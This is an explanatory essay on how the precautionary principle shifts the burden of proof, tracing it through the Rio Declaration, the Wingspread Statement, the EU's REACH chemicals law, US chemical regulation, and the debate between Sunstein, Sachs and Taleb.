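# The Precautionary Principle as a Reversal of the Burden of Proof

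## How does the precautionary principle move the burden of proof?

The precautionary principle is a rule for deciding what to do about activities that might cause serious harm when scientists cannot yet tell whether they will. In its mildest form, it lets a regulator act against a suspected danger before the evidence is complete. Stronger forms also shift the burden of proof, so that a company that wants to sell a new chemical must show that it is safe enough, instead of a regulator having to show that it is dangerous. The idea entered law through West German environmental policy in the 1970s, under the name *Vorsorgeprinzip* (roughly, "principle of foresight"). It spread into international agreements over the next two decades and is now in the treaties of the European Union. Governments have applied it to pollution, fisheries, food and chemicals, and more recently people have invoked it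 for artificial intelligence.

A rule about the burden of proof has to settle four matters, each of which can be decided separately. Suppose a firm wants to sell a new solvent, and a biologist suspects that it poisons fish. The *burden of production* is the duty to supply evidence, whichever side it favours, which here means paying for the fish studies. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the studies are inconclusive. The *standard of proof* is how strong the case has to be, such as "more likely than not" or near-certainty. The *trigger* is the level of suspicion or seriousness at which precaution begins to apply; without one, the firm would have to defend its solvent against every rumour.

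The *default* is what happens while the evidence is undecided. In this case, the solvent is either on sale or stays in the warehouse. The default usually follows the burden of persuasion.

### Rio, 1992

In June 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, a list of 27 principles. Principle 15 is the most widely quoted statement of precaution, but it is narrower than commonly believed.

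The precautionary principle applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", so serious damage counts even if nature would eventually repair it. The wording does not specify how likely the damage must be, or how much evidence is needed to establish a threat.

Where such a threat exists, states may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for delay. Hardly any finding in environmental science is fully certain, so this rule bars a standard that evidence could almost never meet. A ministry that acts only when harm is more likely than not is asking for less than full certainty, so it does not breach Principle 15.

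The last qualification is that states are forbidden to postpone measures only if they are "cost-effective". In practice, the regulator who wants a measure has to make the case that it is worth its cost.

Go back to the solvent. Its makers ask the ministry to wait until toxicologists have settled the question, and Principle 15 takes that argument away from them. They can still argue that the damage would be mild, or that a ban would cost too much. The ministry can plead poverty, because the principle binds states only "according to their capabilities". If any of these arguments succeeds, the solvent stays on sale, and its makers have not had to prove anything. So Rio supplies a rough trigger and puts a ceiling on the standard of proof, while both burdens stay where national law had already put them. (Principle 17 does call for an environmental impact assessment of activities likely to do significant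 harm. That is the declaration's nearest approach to a burden of production, but the drafters did not name who must do the assessing.)

Principle 15 is the model for the *weak version* of the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to put off protective measures. This helps where uncertainty keeps being accepted as an excuse for delay, but it doesn't reverse the burden of proof.

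### Wingspread, 1998

Six years later, North American and European advocates who wanted to go further met in Racine, Wisconsin, on 23–25 January 1998 for a conference on how to implement the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network published the result as the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*. The 32 participants included university scientists, Greenpeace and other campaigners, a steelworkers' union officer, a farmer, a Massachusetts legislator and an official of the Swedish chemicals inspectorate, but the list includes no chemical company. They complained that existing regulation, especially that based on risk assessment, had failed to protect people and the environment, and they pointed to asthma, cancer, birth defects, extinctions and ozone loss.

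As a remedy, they propose that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They also want to take the burden of proof off the public and put it on the activity's "proponent", meaning whoever wants to go ahead with it.

Under the *strong version* of the principle, an activity suspected of posing a serious risk stays restricted until its proponent shows that the risk is acceptable. The Wingspread wording is stronger still because it omits the word "serious". Read literally, it covers any threat of harm, including the minor risks of a new bus route.

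The participants also did not distinguish between the two parts of the burden they were moving, the duty to supply evidence and the risk of losing if it fails to convince. The natural reading is that the proponent bears both. The statement does not specify who must be convinced, or whether the proponent must show that the activity is harmless, that its harm is tolerable, or that it does less harm than the alternatives. Hardly anyone could prove the first about anything, while regulators of medicines ask for something like the second every day. The statement's closing lines, which call for examining "the full range of alternatives, including no action", point towards the third, but only as a matter of procedure. The statement also sets no standard of proof. Much of the later disagreement is about how to settle these questions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that the strong version,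 taken literally, forbids every option including inaction, while Nassim Taleb and colleagues would demand near-certainty of safety, though only where ruin is possible.

Some sympathisers thought the statement too timid. Jeff Howard, in *Eight Tenets of Precaution*, a commentary on the text, pointed out that causes are rarely fully established in environmental affairs, and that waiting until they are nearly always means acting too late. He wanted precaution to be the default for all technological decisions, with past decisions open to re-examination. He also came closer than the statement did to specifying what evidence should count. His example was a proposed ban on most industrial uses of chlorine. Regulators knew little about most individual chlorinated compounds, but in his view they knew enough about the class to restrict all of it, because "knowledge of broad patterns trumps ignorance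 of detail". Regulators would then need far less evidence to make their case, but harmless members of a class would be restricted along with the harmful ones unless somebody paid to clear them.

### REACH, 2006

Neither Rio nor Wingspread could prohibit the sale of a chemical. That takes a statute, and the most ambitious is REACH, the EU's law on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006). Article 1(3) makes manufacturers, importers and industrial users responsible for ensuring that their substances do not adversely affect health or the environment, and adds that the law's provisions are "underpinned by the precautionary principle". Taken alone, this resembles Wingspread, but the operative articles distribute the burdens in three different ways.

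| Procedure | Trigger | Who supplies the evidence | What somebody must show | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | One tonne a year per company | The company | That the required data are there | Sales continue |
| Authorisation | The substance is on a list of especially hazardous ones | Authorities for the listing, then the applicant | That the risk is under control, or that benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists | The applicant loses |
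| Restriction | Authorities suspect an uncontrolled risk | Authorities | That the risk is unacceptable and needs EU-wide action | Sales continue |

Registration is based on Article 5, headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must file a dossier with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) covering the substance's identity, uses, classification, safe handling and test results. The requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and from 100 tonnes the company must also propose further tests. Polymers are exempt, and a substance used for product research can be exempted for five years.

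Tonnage triggers registration, with no suspicion of harm required, so registration reaches further than anything in the Wingspread Statement. But it imposes only a burden of production. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete before a registration goes through, and under Article 20 that check does not cover the quality of the data. Market access does not depend on what the data show, either. A firm that files honest and complete evidence that its product causes cancer has complied with Article 5, and sales can be stopped only through one of the other two procedures.

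The burden of persuasion moves to companies through authorisation, which covers substances that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, substances that persist and accumulate in living things, and others of equivalent concern. A company does not have to justify a substance until a national government, or ECHA at the Commission's request, has prepared a dossier showing that it meets the criteria. Once the substance is on the law's Annex XIV, nobody may sell or use it after its "sunset date" without permission. An applicant can get permission by documenting that the risk is "adequately controlled", but not for substances that have no known safe threshold or that persist and accumulate. The Commission may permit these only if "socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk" and no suitable alternative exists. Even then, the permission comes up for review after a set period.

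Under the restriction procedure, the burden of proof returns to the authorities, as in older regulation. ECHA or a national government must assemble a dossier showing that EU-wide action is necessary. One committee has nine months to give its opinion on the risk and another has twelve months to give its opinion on the costs, and then the Commission drafts a measure. If the dossier does not meet the formal requirements and is not corrected in time, the procedure ends and the substance stays on sale. The exception is consumer uses of substances already classified as carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic to reproduction, which the Commission can restrict without a dossier.

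### One pair of pigments

Two lead chromate pigments, one yellow and one red, illustrate how authorisation works. Manufacturers used them in road markings, metal paints and industrial plastics. They contain lead, which damages children's brain development, and chromium VI, which can cause lung tumours. Both went onto Annex XIV, with a sunset date of 21 May 2015 and an application deadline eighteen months earlier.

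The company DCC Maastricht applied on 19 November 2013, two days before that deadline, for six uses of each pigment. Under Article 58, a use covered by a timely application may continue past the sunset date until the Commission decides. So although the applicant had the burden of persuasion, the uses could continue by default while it waited.

The Commission granted permission with conditions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of 25 February 2021, Commission v Sweden* (2021) records that one condition required the company's customers to send ECHA information on whether alternatives were suitable and available, with detailed proof that they needed the pigments. This condition is odd because the applicant had to show that there were no suitable alternatives before getting permission, yet the Commission granted permission first and asked for the evidence afterwards.

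Sweden sued. It argued that it had managed without such paints for 30 years, according to ClientEarth's *Media reaction* (2021), a statement by an environmental law charity that campaigns on chemicals. The EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in March 2019, and the Court of Justice left the annulment standing in 2021. In a passage that ECHA later quoted in its account of the case, the judges held that where uncertainties remain about alternatives, the applicant "has not discharged the burden of proof" and cannot have the authorisation. This is a clear reversal of the burden of persuasion, because remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

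The two sides drew different lessons. ClientEarth's *Translating the judgment on lead chromate authorisation into action* (2019) stressed that the applicant "bears the risk" of an inconclusive answer, and that neither ECHA's economic committee nor outside parties have to prove that substitutes exist. Anne-Marie Vass, in the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), added the incentive argument that companies that had already invested in safer products ought to profit from it. Keller and Heckman, a law firm that advises businesses, agreed that reversing the burden was one of the reasons for adopting REACH, and that authorisation does so more than perhaps any other part of the law. It warned companies that the Commission can no longer make up for flaws in an application by granting it for a shorter time or on tighter conditions.

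Industry has a fair point that this burden is hard to meet. ECHA noted that the judgment introduced a question it had not previously considered, whether suitable alternatives are available in general and not just to the applicant. A firm knows much less about other firms' production lines than about its own, and showing that nothing suitable exists anywhere comes close to proving a universal negative. But a question limited to the applicant would have excluded evidence such as Sweden's three decades without the paints.

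### The American contrast

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the regulator. To restrict a chemical, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it presented an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the least burdensome rule that would address that risk. Even to order tests, the agency generally needed some grounds for thinking that the chemical might be risky, although the tests were meant to find out whether it was. Manufacturers had to notify the EPA of new chemicals, but they could go ahead if the agency took no action within the review period.

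Asbestos is the best-known example of a regulator failing to meet the burden of proof. The EPA spent ten years building its case for a ban and issued the rule in 1989. A federal appeals court struck down most of it in 1991, largely because the judges found that the agency had not shown that lesser measures would be inadequate. If the EPA could not meet its burden for asbestos, it would have difficulty meeting it for other substances.

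In 2016 Congress amended the act to drop the least-burdensome requirement, have the EPA judge whether a risk is unreasonable without weighing costs, require the agency to work through existing chemicals, and make it easier for the agency to order tests. The larger change is that the EPA must now make a finding on each new chemical before manufacture begins, and must impose limits in the meantime if it has too little information to judge. A lack of information therefore now counts against the manufacturer of a new chemical. The EPA must still establish unreasonable risk before it can restrict chemicals already on the market, so the burden of persuasion for those has not moved.

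### What REACH has delivered

REACH has produced evidence on a large scale. When the last deadline for chemicals already in commerce passed in May 2018, companies had registered about 21,500 substances, by ECHA's count. The European Commission's review of the law that year put the cost of the first two rounds of registration at more than €2 billion, and the potential benefits to health and the environment at around €100 billion over 25 to 30 years. The cost is money companies have spent, but the benefit is a projection, so the ratio between them is less reliable than its size suggests.

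ECHA found important data missing in roughly three-quarters of the dossiers it examined in depth in 2018. It picks many of its targets because they look weak, so the share across all dossiers is probably lower. Still, one would expect such gaps when companies bear a burden of production but little burden of persuasion, because a company can stay on the market with a poor dossier until someone examines it. The EU has since raised the share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%.

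Imports are a bigger problem because some are never registered, so the "no data, no market" rule depends on customs checks. The Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for ministers, reports on 2,603 inspections in 29 countries. Inspectors found that a third of the substances in the imported mixtures they checked lacked a legally required registration, and that 16% of the restricted substances they checked broke the rules.

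Restrictions, for which the authorities must make the case, are adopted slowly. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counted 11 adopted since 2022, with six more in the final stages. That is a small number compared with the 21,500 registered substances, but a single restriction can cover a whole family of chemicals, and most registered substances presumably need none.

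In 2020 the Commission promised to fix much of this in a full revision of REACH, but it has now dropped the revision for this political term. Its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a first draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that no proposal would follow because companies needed legal certainty. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), that appears to rule out registration for polymers and any redesign of authorisation. The Commission could still ask for more data on low-tonnage chemicals, since it can amend the law's annexes without Parliament. Environment ministers discussed the matter on 25 June and, as Agence Europe's *European Ministers agree not to reopen REACH* reported, preferred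 targeted adjustments for now.

Chemical industry groups welcomed the decision, citing global competition. Campaigners blamed lobbying. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) cites Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbyists and counted 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society. The environmental and health networks EEB and HEAL (2026) wrote to the Commission on 29 June, four days after the ministers' meeting, to ask for other measures against the most harmful chemicals.

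The lobbying reflects a real disagreement about what should trigger the shift in burden. The trade group pinfa's *REACH revision abandoned* (2026) describes a ten-point plan from Cefic, the European chemical industry's main association, for regulating on analysed risk and not on hazard alone. A hazard is the harm a substance can do, while risk also depends on how much of it reaches people. Authorisation starts from hazard, so the authorities can shift the burden to a company without first proving that people are exposed. If they had to analyse the risk first, much of the burden of production would return to them. The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reports that the package of simpler chemicals rules EU ministers approved in November 2026 deals with labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers. The package leaves REACH's division of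 the burdens unchanged.

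## Does reversing the burden of proof leave regulators unable to decide?

Chemical companies complain that REACH shifts the burden of proof too early. Cass Sunstein makes a more basic objection, that a rule reversing the burden gives regulators no way to choose. He set it out in the law review article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and again in the book *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he calls the principle incoherent and potentially paralysing.

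Sunstein does not object to the weak version. In the article he calls it a truism, though a useful one, because private groups demand unambiguous evidence of harm before they will accept regulation. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until scientists were sure it was a problem.

He sorts the other versions using a list by Richard Stewart, also a law professor. Stewart's "nonpreclusion" version is the weak one. Under his "margin of safety" version, regulators should set limits below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. Under the "best available technology" version, people whose activity might do substantial harm must use that technology unless they can show that the activity poses "no appreciable risk". The "prohibitory" version bans the activity outright, with the same exception. Only the last two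 versions shift the burden of persuasion, and both require the proponent to show a great deal.

The strong principle that Sunstein criticizes is close to the prohibitory version. As he defines it, it requires regulation of any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. The danger must have some scientific plausibility, but not much.

### The paralysis argument

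According to the article, regulating an activity can cause harm, and so can leaving it alone. Usually nobody can rule out either harm in advance. A rule against imposing even unproven risks therefore forbids regulation, inaction and every compromise between them, so it gives regulators no direction.

Drug approval is an example in both texts. Suppose a new heart drug looks likely to prevent 1,000 deaths a year, but an animal study hints that it damages the liver. The regulator can ask for two more years of trials. These protect patients if the liver damage is real, but if it isn't, 2,000 people die waiting for a good drug, a harm known as "drug lag".

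The strong principle forbids releasing the drug, because its maker has not shown that the suspected serious risk of release is acceptable. It also forbids delaying the drug, because the regulator has not shown that the suspected serious risk of delay is acceptable. The regulator can't settle this in advance, because only the trials will show whether the drug works and therefore whether delaying it leads to deaths. A one-year trial would breach the principle twice, by releasing a less-tested drug and by making patients wait for it.

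This is a *risk trade-off*, a case in which reducing one risk creates or prolongs another. Here the precaution removes a benefit, but in other cases it introduces a substitute hazard. For example, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate.

Sunstein then extends the argument to any expensive regulation. Some researchers estimate that society loses one life for every $7.25 million it spends on regulation, because the spending makes people poorer and poorer people die younger. Others put the figure at $15 million. A proposed US limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year, which at the lower figure means about 28 deaths, while the limit might have saved between 5 and 112 lives. Sunstein doesn't vouch for these estimates, and he acknowledges that the effect itself is disputed. His argument requires only that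 the effect be possible, because the precautionary principle applies to possible harms.

The paralysis argument is weakest in assuming that a delay or a ban needs justifying in the same way as a new product. The Wingspread wording puts the burden on "the proponent of an activity", which can be read to mean only the drug company. On that reading, regulators are not paralysed, because they can simply make the drug wait. Sunstein answers that the principle gives guidance only to people who wear blinders. So anyone who counts the risks of the drug but ignores the risks of the delay needs a good reason. Sunstein thinks the usual reasons are psychological.

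### Five habits of thought

People mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, which psychologists call *loss aversion*. A patient whose liver fails has lost something, so the case attracts more attention than that of a patient who dies for lack of an unreleased drug and has only failed to gain it. A *belief that nature is benign* adds to this by making human inventions look like the main source of danger. In a survey Sunstein cites, 85% of toxicologists rejected the idea that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than man-made ones.

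The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. People buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and let it lapse as the memory fades. In *probability neglect*, people hardly consider the odds. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a $20 penalty, and the median answer rose from $1 for a 1% chance to $18 for a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10.

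The broadest of the five is *system neglect*, the failure to see that changing one thing changes others. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner had people manage a simulated region by computer, and many, including highly educated professionals, ruined it. For example, they added cattle without foreseeing the overgrazing. Similarly, parents in New York demanded that the city remove asbestos from schools, but decided it could stay when they learned that the schools would have to close for weeks.

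In *Behind the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of the 2005 book, Sunstein describes the same five habits and adds that politicians and interest groups exploit them.

These findings are good evidence that people often apply the principle one-sidedly, but they don't show that every one-sided application is a mistake. Some habits of thought lead people to take too little precaution. Sunstein grants in the article that people are unrealistically optimistic and neglect the distant future. The legal scholar David Dana has similarly defended the principle as a corrective for people's tendency to avoid a sure loss now and accept an uncertain one later.

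### Weighing by expected value

What Sunstein wants is for regulators to look at the risks on every side and weigh them. His article gives the example of a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss:

1/100,000 × 100,000 deaths = 1 death

Suppose that a precaution would remove this risk but carried its own 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 5,000 people. Its expected loss is five deaths, so it would do more harm than good. A harmless precaution would be worth taking if it cost little enough. Sunstein cites an estimate that people will pay about $5 million to save one statistical life, and a strict calculation would make that the most to spend per expected death prevented.

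He seems willing to go higher, since he says such a risk justifies spending "a lot of money". He also points out that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's expected loss is slightly smaller. People buy insurance for the same reason. The larger difficulty is that the method needs a probability. If the odds of the disaster could be anywhere between one in a thousand and one in ten million, the expected loss is anywhere between 100 deaths and a hundredth of a death, and the calculation does little to help regulators decide.

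### Sachs's defence

Noah Sachs, a law professor at the University of Richmond, replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) that Sunstein attacked a caricature. Sachs traces Sunstein's definition to a campaigner's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee and the declaration of a 1994 conference on Europe's seas, both obscure sources. He quotes Sunstein's admission in *Laws of Fear* that the strongest versions may be "a position that no one is ultimately willing to hold".

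Under Sachs's own definition, regulation should apply presumptively when an activity or product poses *serious* threats to health or the environment, even if scientists do not fully understand them. The proponent then has the burden of overcoming that presumption. The word "serious" excludes trivial dangers, and Sachs also excludes activities with no credible evidence of risk. These are sensible fixes, but they don't help with the heart drug, because both releasing it and delaying it threaten lives.

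His better argument is that the United States has reversed the burden for medicines for decades, and the system works. In the 1930s a supposed antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, poisoned more than 100 people, and Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring review before sale. At first an application counted as approved unless the government objected. Since 1962 the company has had to wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the drug. It must give the agency convincing evidence that the drug is safe and effective, and selling the drug before approval is a crime.

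The FDA still reaches decisions under a reversed burden of proof, which it should struggle to do if Sunstein were right about reversed burdens in general. Sachs adds that the American drug industry became the most innovative and profitable in the world under this system. This refutes the claim that a reversed burden prevents decisions. It is much weaker evidence that the FDA strikes the right balance, because profits don't reflect the deaths of patients waiting for drugs, and nobody can count the drugs that companies never developed. The FDA evidently took delays in approval seriously, since it created three faster routes for important drugs. Sachs thinks those routes show that a precautionary system can adjust to trade-offs. He makes the same point about the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, whose negotiators banned the pesticide DDT worldwide but let countries register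 to keep using it against malarial mosquitoes.

Sachs also has a reason for treating the two sides differently that doesn't depend on any of the five habits. When the government has the burden of proof, a company is better off not testing its own product, because bad results could only hurt it. Reversing the burden gives the company a reason to test, and the company is the party best placed to do so. But he accepts that this can't work for natural disasters or epidemics, which have no proponent.

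### Does the principle need cost-benefit analysis after all?

Sachs lets legislatures decide what the proponent must show. He says they could require proof that an activity's benefits exceed its costs, and one route to authorisation under REACH takes this form. Sunstein could fairly call this a concession. He wrote in 2003 that a principle amended to deal with trade-offs becomes "much less distinctive" and starts to resemble cost-benefit analysis. He also remarked of the Wingspread Statement that "everything depends on what those with the burden of proof must show".

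The heart drug example supports his point. If the maker must show that there is no appreciable risk, the drug will probably never reach a pharmacy, but it may well do so if the maker must show that the benefits exceed the risks. The company bears the burden of proof in both cases, so the outcome depends on the test. Real drug regulation relies mostly on the second test. For example, the FDA approves chemotherapy drugs, which are poisonous, because they work against cancer, which is worse.

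Sachs replies that legislatures have other tests to choose from. A hazardous waste site must meet fixed construction and monitoring standards, and a doctor must prove competence before practising. Licensing reduces the supply of doctors, yet nobody weighs the costs and benefits of each one. But a legislature still needs a reason to license doctors and not, say, chainsaw makers. Sachs suggests criteria including the cost of running a review, whether the courts could deal with the harm afterwards, and whether people consent to the risk. Applying these criteria is an informal way of weighing costs and benefits.

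Cost-benefit analysis isn't enough either, because one side still has to lose when the numbers are missing. Under the old US chemicals law that side was the government, and by Sachs's count the EPA restricted only five chemicals in 35 years, which he calls "paralysis by analysis". So Sunstein is right that the precautionary principle cannot supply its own test, but a legislature that supplies one can reverse the burden of proof without leaving regulators unable to decide.

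Gregory Mandel and James Thuo Gathii give Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* a similarly mixed review in *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle* (2006). They see merit in his critique, but find that his proposals neither solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis nor bring social values into decisions about threats. They recommend rethinking the precautionary principle so that it survives his objections.

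### The Anti-Catastrophe Principle

Sunstein deliberately offered no replacement for the precautionary principle in 2003, but in *Laws of Fear* he proposed three: close attention to costs and benefits, policies that steer people towards better choices without removing their freedom to choose, and a narrow *Anti-Catastrophe Principle* for the most serious risks.

He explains that principle in a chapter called *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*. It applies to catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, so expected value is no help. Regulators might then do best to follow *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. His emphasis had changed since 2003, when he warned that worst-case thinking would draw resources towards whatever regulators understood least. According to Sachs, the book limits the principle to cases where the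 cost of reducing the danger is "not huge". Sachs objects that preventing a catastrophe nearly always costs a great deal.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein illustrates maximin with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you choose B. If you knew that A would almost certainly pay the $100, you might reasonably prefer A, so the rule makes most sense when the odds are unknown. The political philosopher John Rawls added two conditions, that the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees and that the other options have outcomes one can hardly accept.

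Regulation often fails to meet the condition about gains. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but he finds it attractive in some circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. His later book *Averting Catastrophe* defends the rule for officials who lack important information and face a catastrophic worst case.

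The 2024 article also shows that regulators can sometimes do without both probabilities and maximin. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having wherever the true figure falls. This shortcut fails when the ranges of possible costs and benefits overlap. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case may then impose high costs and risks, forfeit enormous benefits, or create new dangers whose odds are just as unknown. Those new dangers partly revive the paralysis argument. Maximin can still rank two options if one has a milder worst case, but it ranks them equally if the precaution could itself lead to an equal catastrophe.

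Sunstein's replacement also leaves open who has the burden of proof. Gardiner would count only "realistic" threats, so someone has to show that a catastrophe is realistic before maximin applies. The decision may depend on whether that is the regulator or the company.

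## Does the possibility of ruin justify the reversal?

Sunstein did not assign the burden of proof for catastrophic risks. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Nassim Taleb, who studies risk at New York University, and his co-authors put it on whoever proposes the activity. His co-authors are the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, who study complex systems.

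They defend a strong version of the principle but apply it only when harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, as with human extinction. In those cases the proponent must show with "scientific near-certainty" that the activity is safe before it can proceed. They leave other risks to ordinary risk management, including cost-benefit analysis, so they could accept Sunstein's way of weighing the heart drug.

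### Repeated exposure

*Ruin* is a loss from which the exposed system cannot recover, as when a species goes extinct or a gambler loses everything and has nothing left to bet.

Suppose that each exposure to some danger carries a chance p of ruin. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin somewhere along the way is therefore:

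1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 in 10,000, the risk builds up like this:

| Exposures | Chance of ruin by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable". They reason that anyone who accepts one such risk as small enough has no grounds for refusing the next.

But the formula assumes that p stays the same, that the exposures are independent and that they never stop. If p starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with each exposure, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 0.02%. If p stays at 1 in 10,000 but people stop after a hundred exposures, the chance is about 1%. That is appalling if ruin means extinction, but ruin is still far from inevitable.

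Independence is the doubtful assumption for crops. Suppose a new crop has a 1% chance of having a hidden flaw that would bring a 10% chance of ruin every year, and is otherwise harmless. Farmers could plant it for a thousand years and the total chance of ruin would still not exceed 1%, because planting it again doesn't create the flaw. The formula fits better when a society approves thousands of different technologies, each with its own small risk. That is a good reason to limit the total risk, which regulators can easily overlook when they judge one product at a time.

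### The infinite-cost argument

Taleb and colleagues also have an argument that works for a single exposure. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts, so destruction that lasts forever is infinitely harmful. Multiplying by any probability above zero leaves it infinite:

1/1,000,000 × ∞ = ∞

One argument for the reversal is that potential gains are necessarily finite, so no gain can make up for even a tiny chance of ruin. This is doubtful by the argument's own measure, because the benefit of eradicating a disease would also last as long as there was anyone to enjoy it.

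A bigger problem appears when doing nothing could also end in ruin. Suppose astronomers find a comet with a one-in-ten chance of wiping out humanity. A mission could deflect it but would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing the collision. Nearly everyone would launch the mission. Yet both options have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation cannot rank them.

Taleb and his co-authors warn that preventive action can create new system-wide risks, and they would rather remove the source of a threat than add something to counter it. This is sensible advice about pollution, but nobody can remove a comet by abstaining from something. The physicist David Deutsch makes the related objection that avoiding everything not known to be safe presupposes that innovation makes the world worse. A blogger takes up this objection in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (Conjectures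 and Refutations, 2019).

One could repair the argument by no longer treating ruin as infinitely bad and instead choosing the option with the lowest chance of ruin. The comet mission is then clearly the better choice. But this rule requires estimating the chance of ruin both with and without an activity, and a proponent could justify the activity by showing that it lowers the total chance, without showing that it is nearly certain to be safe.

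### Fat tails and the four quadrants

The authors decide which risks belong under the principle by looking at how extreme events are distributed. Human weight has *thin tails*, because even the heaviest person hardly affects the total weight of a large crowd. Wealth is *fat-tailed*, because one billionaire can own more than everyone else in the crowd together. The authors formally define losses as fat-tailed if, when their sum is very large, the cause is almost always a single very large loss. Years of small losses are therefore a poor guide to how large the worst loss could be.

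Taleb and colleagues think connections between the parts of a system make extreme outcomes more likely. Independent shocks tend to cancel out, while connected ones can set each other off. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks had become more dependent on one another, but economic data since the 1980s had looked so stable that economists spoke of a "great moderation".

Combining the two distinctions gives four quadrants:

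| | Local harm | System-wide harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | Safe | Safe, but take calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | Safe, but manage risks rigorously | Apply the precautionary principle |

In the last quadrant, more uncertainty calls for more caution. The authors argue that unsettled science means a wider range of possible outcomes, with more of that range beyond the point of ruin. They therefore reject the argument a company might make that regulators should leave it alone because the science is unsettled. Better-than-expected outcomes don't compensate, because they can't undo ruin. The added uncertainty hardly matters with thin tails, where the chance of ruin might rise from 10^−40 to 10^−30, but with fat tails that chance starts much higher. By this reasoning, people who distrust climate models should be more worried about emissions.

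This is right if doubt widens the range of possible outcomes without moving its centre. But some doubts are about whether the danger exists at all. If biologists find that a suspected mechanism for disaster probably doesn't work, the chance of ruin falls, even though the range of outcomes may still be wide.

### Crops and reactors

The authors leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis. A reactor accident can be terrible, but its effects stay regional, and researchers have studied radiation for decades. They would apply the principle to nuclear power in large quantities. (Taleb disclosed that an American nuclear industry association had paid him for lecturing in 2011.)

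Genetically modified (GM) crops, by contrast, "fall squarely" under the principle in their view, even in small amounts. The plants can spread and cross with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate them. Nearly everyone eats them, since by 2014 almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were modified. In traditional breeding, a harmful variety tends to die out locally. Engineers can move a gene from a fish into a tomato, and seed companies can spread the result over huge areas within a few seasons. A single crop planted over large areas also has the same weaknesses everywhere, as in the Irish potato famine.

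The authors call the objection that modified crops prevent famine "deceitful", like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policies. For example, the United States was burning over 40% of its corn crop as ethanol, enough by their figures to feed two-thirds of a billion people. That is a fair point about hunger in 2014, but it doesn't cover every case. If a disease were destroying the world's wheat and only a modified variety resisted it, refusing to plant that variety could itself be ruinous.

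They have a stronger reply to the paralysis argument, in which critics say that nothing is totally safe and that people still cross the road. They answer that people cross with their eyes open, and that one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's. They also fault Sunstein for not distinguishing local harm from global ruin when he criticises the belief that nature is benign. They say nature can have a long record of avoiding ruin without being benign.

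They answer the point that modified crops have done no harm so far by saying that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next one safe. But someone playing Russian roulette knows there is a bullet in the gun. With the imaginary crop above, twenty harmless years would reduce the chance of a hidden flaw from 1% to about 0.12%. However, if the flaw caused ruin only once in 10,000 years on average, we would learn almost nothing from twenty harmless years.

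### Who has to prove that a risk is system-wide?

Critics mostly dispute the classification, not the mathematics. A post on the sceptics' site The NESS (2014) called the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute and biologically naive. It concludes that the matter "still comes down to how risky you think specific GMO species are", and finds no scientific reason to think transferred genes are inherently risky.

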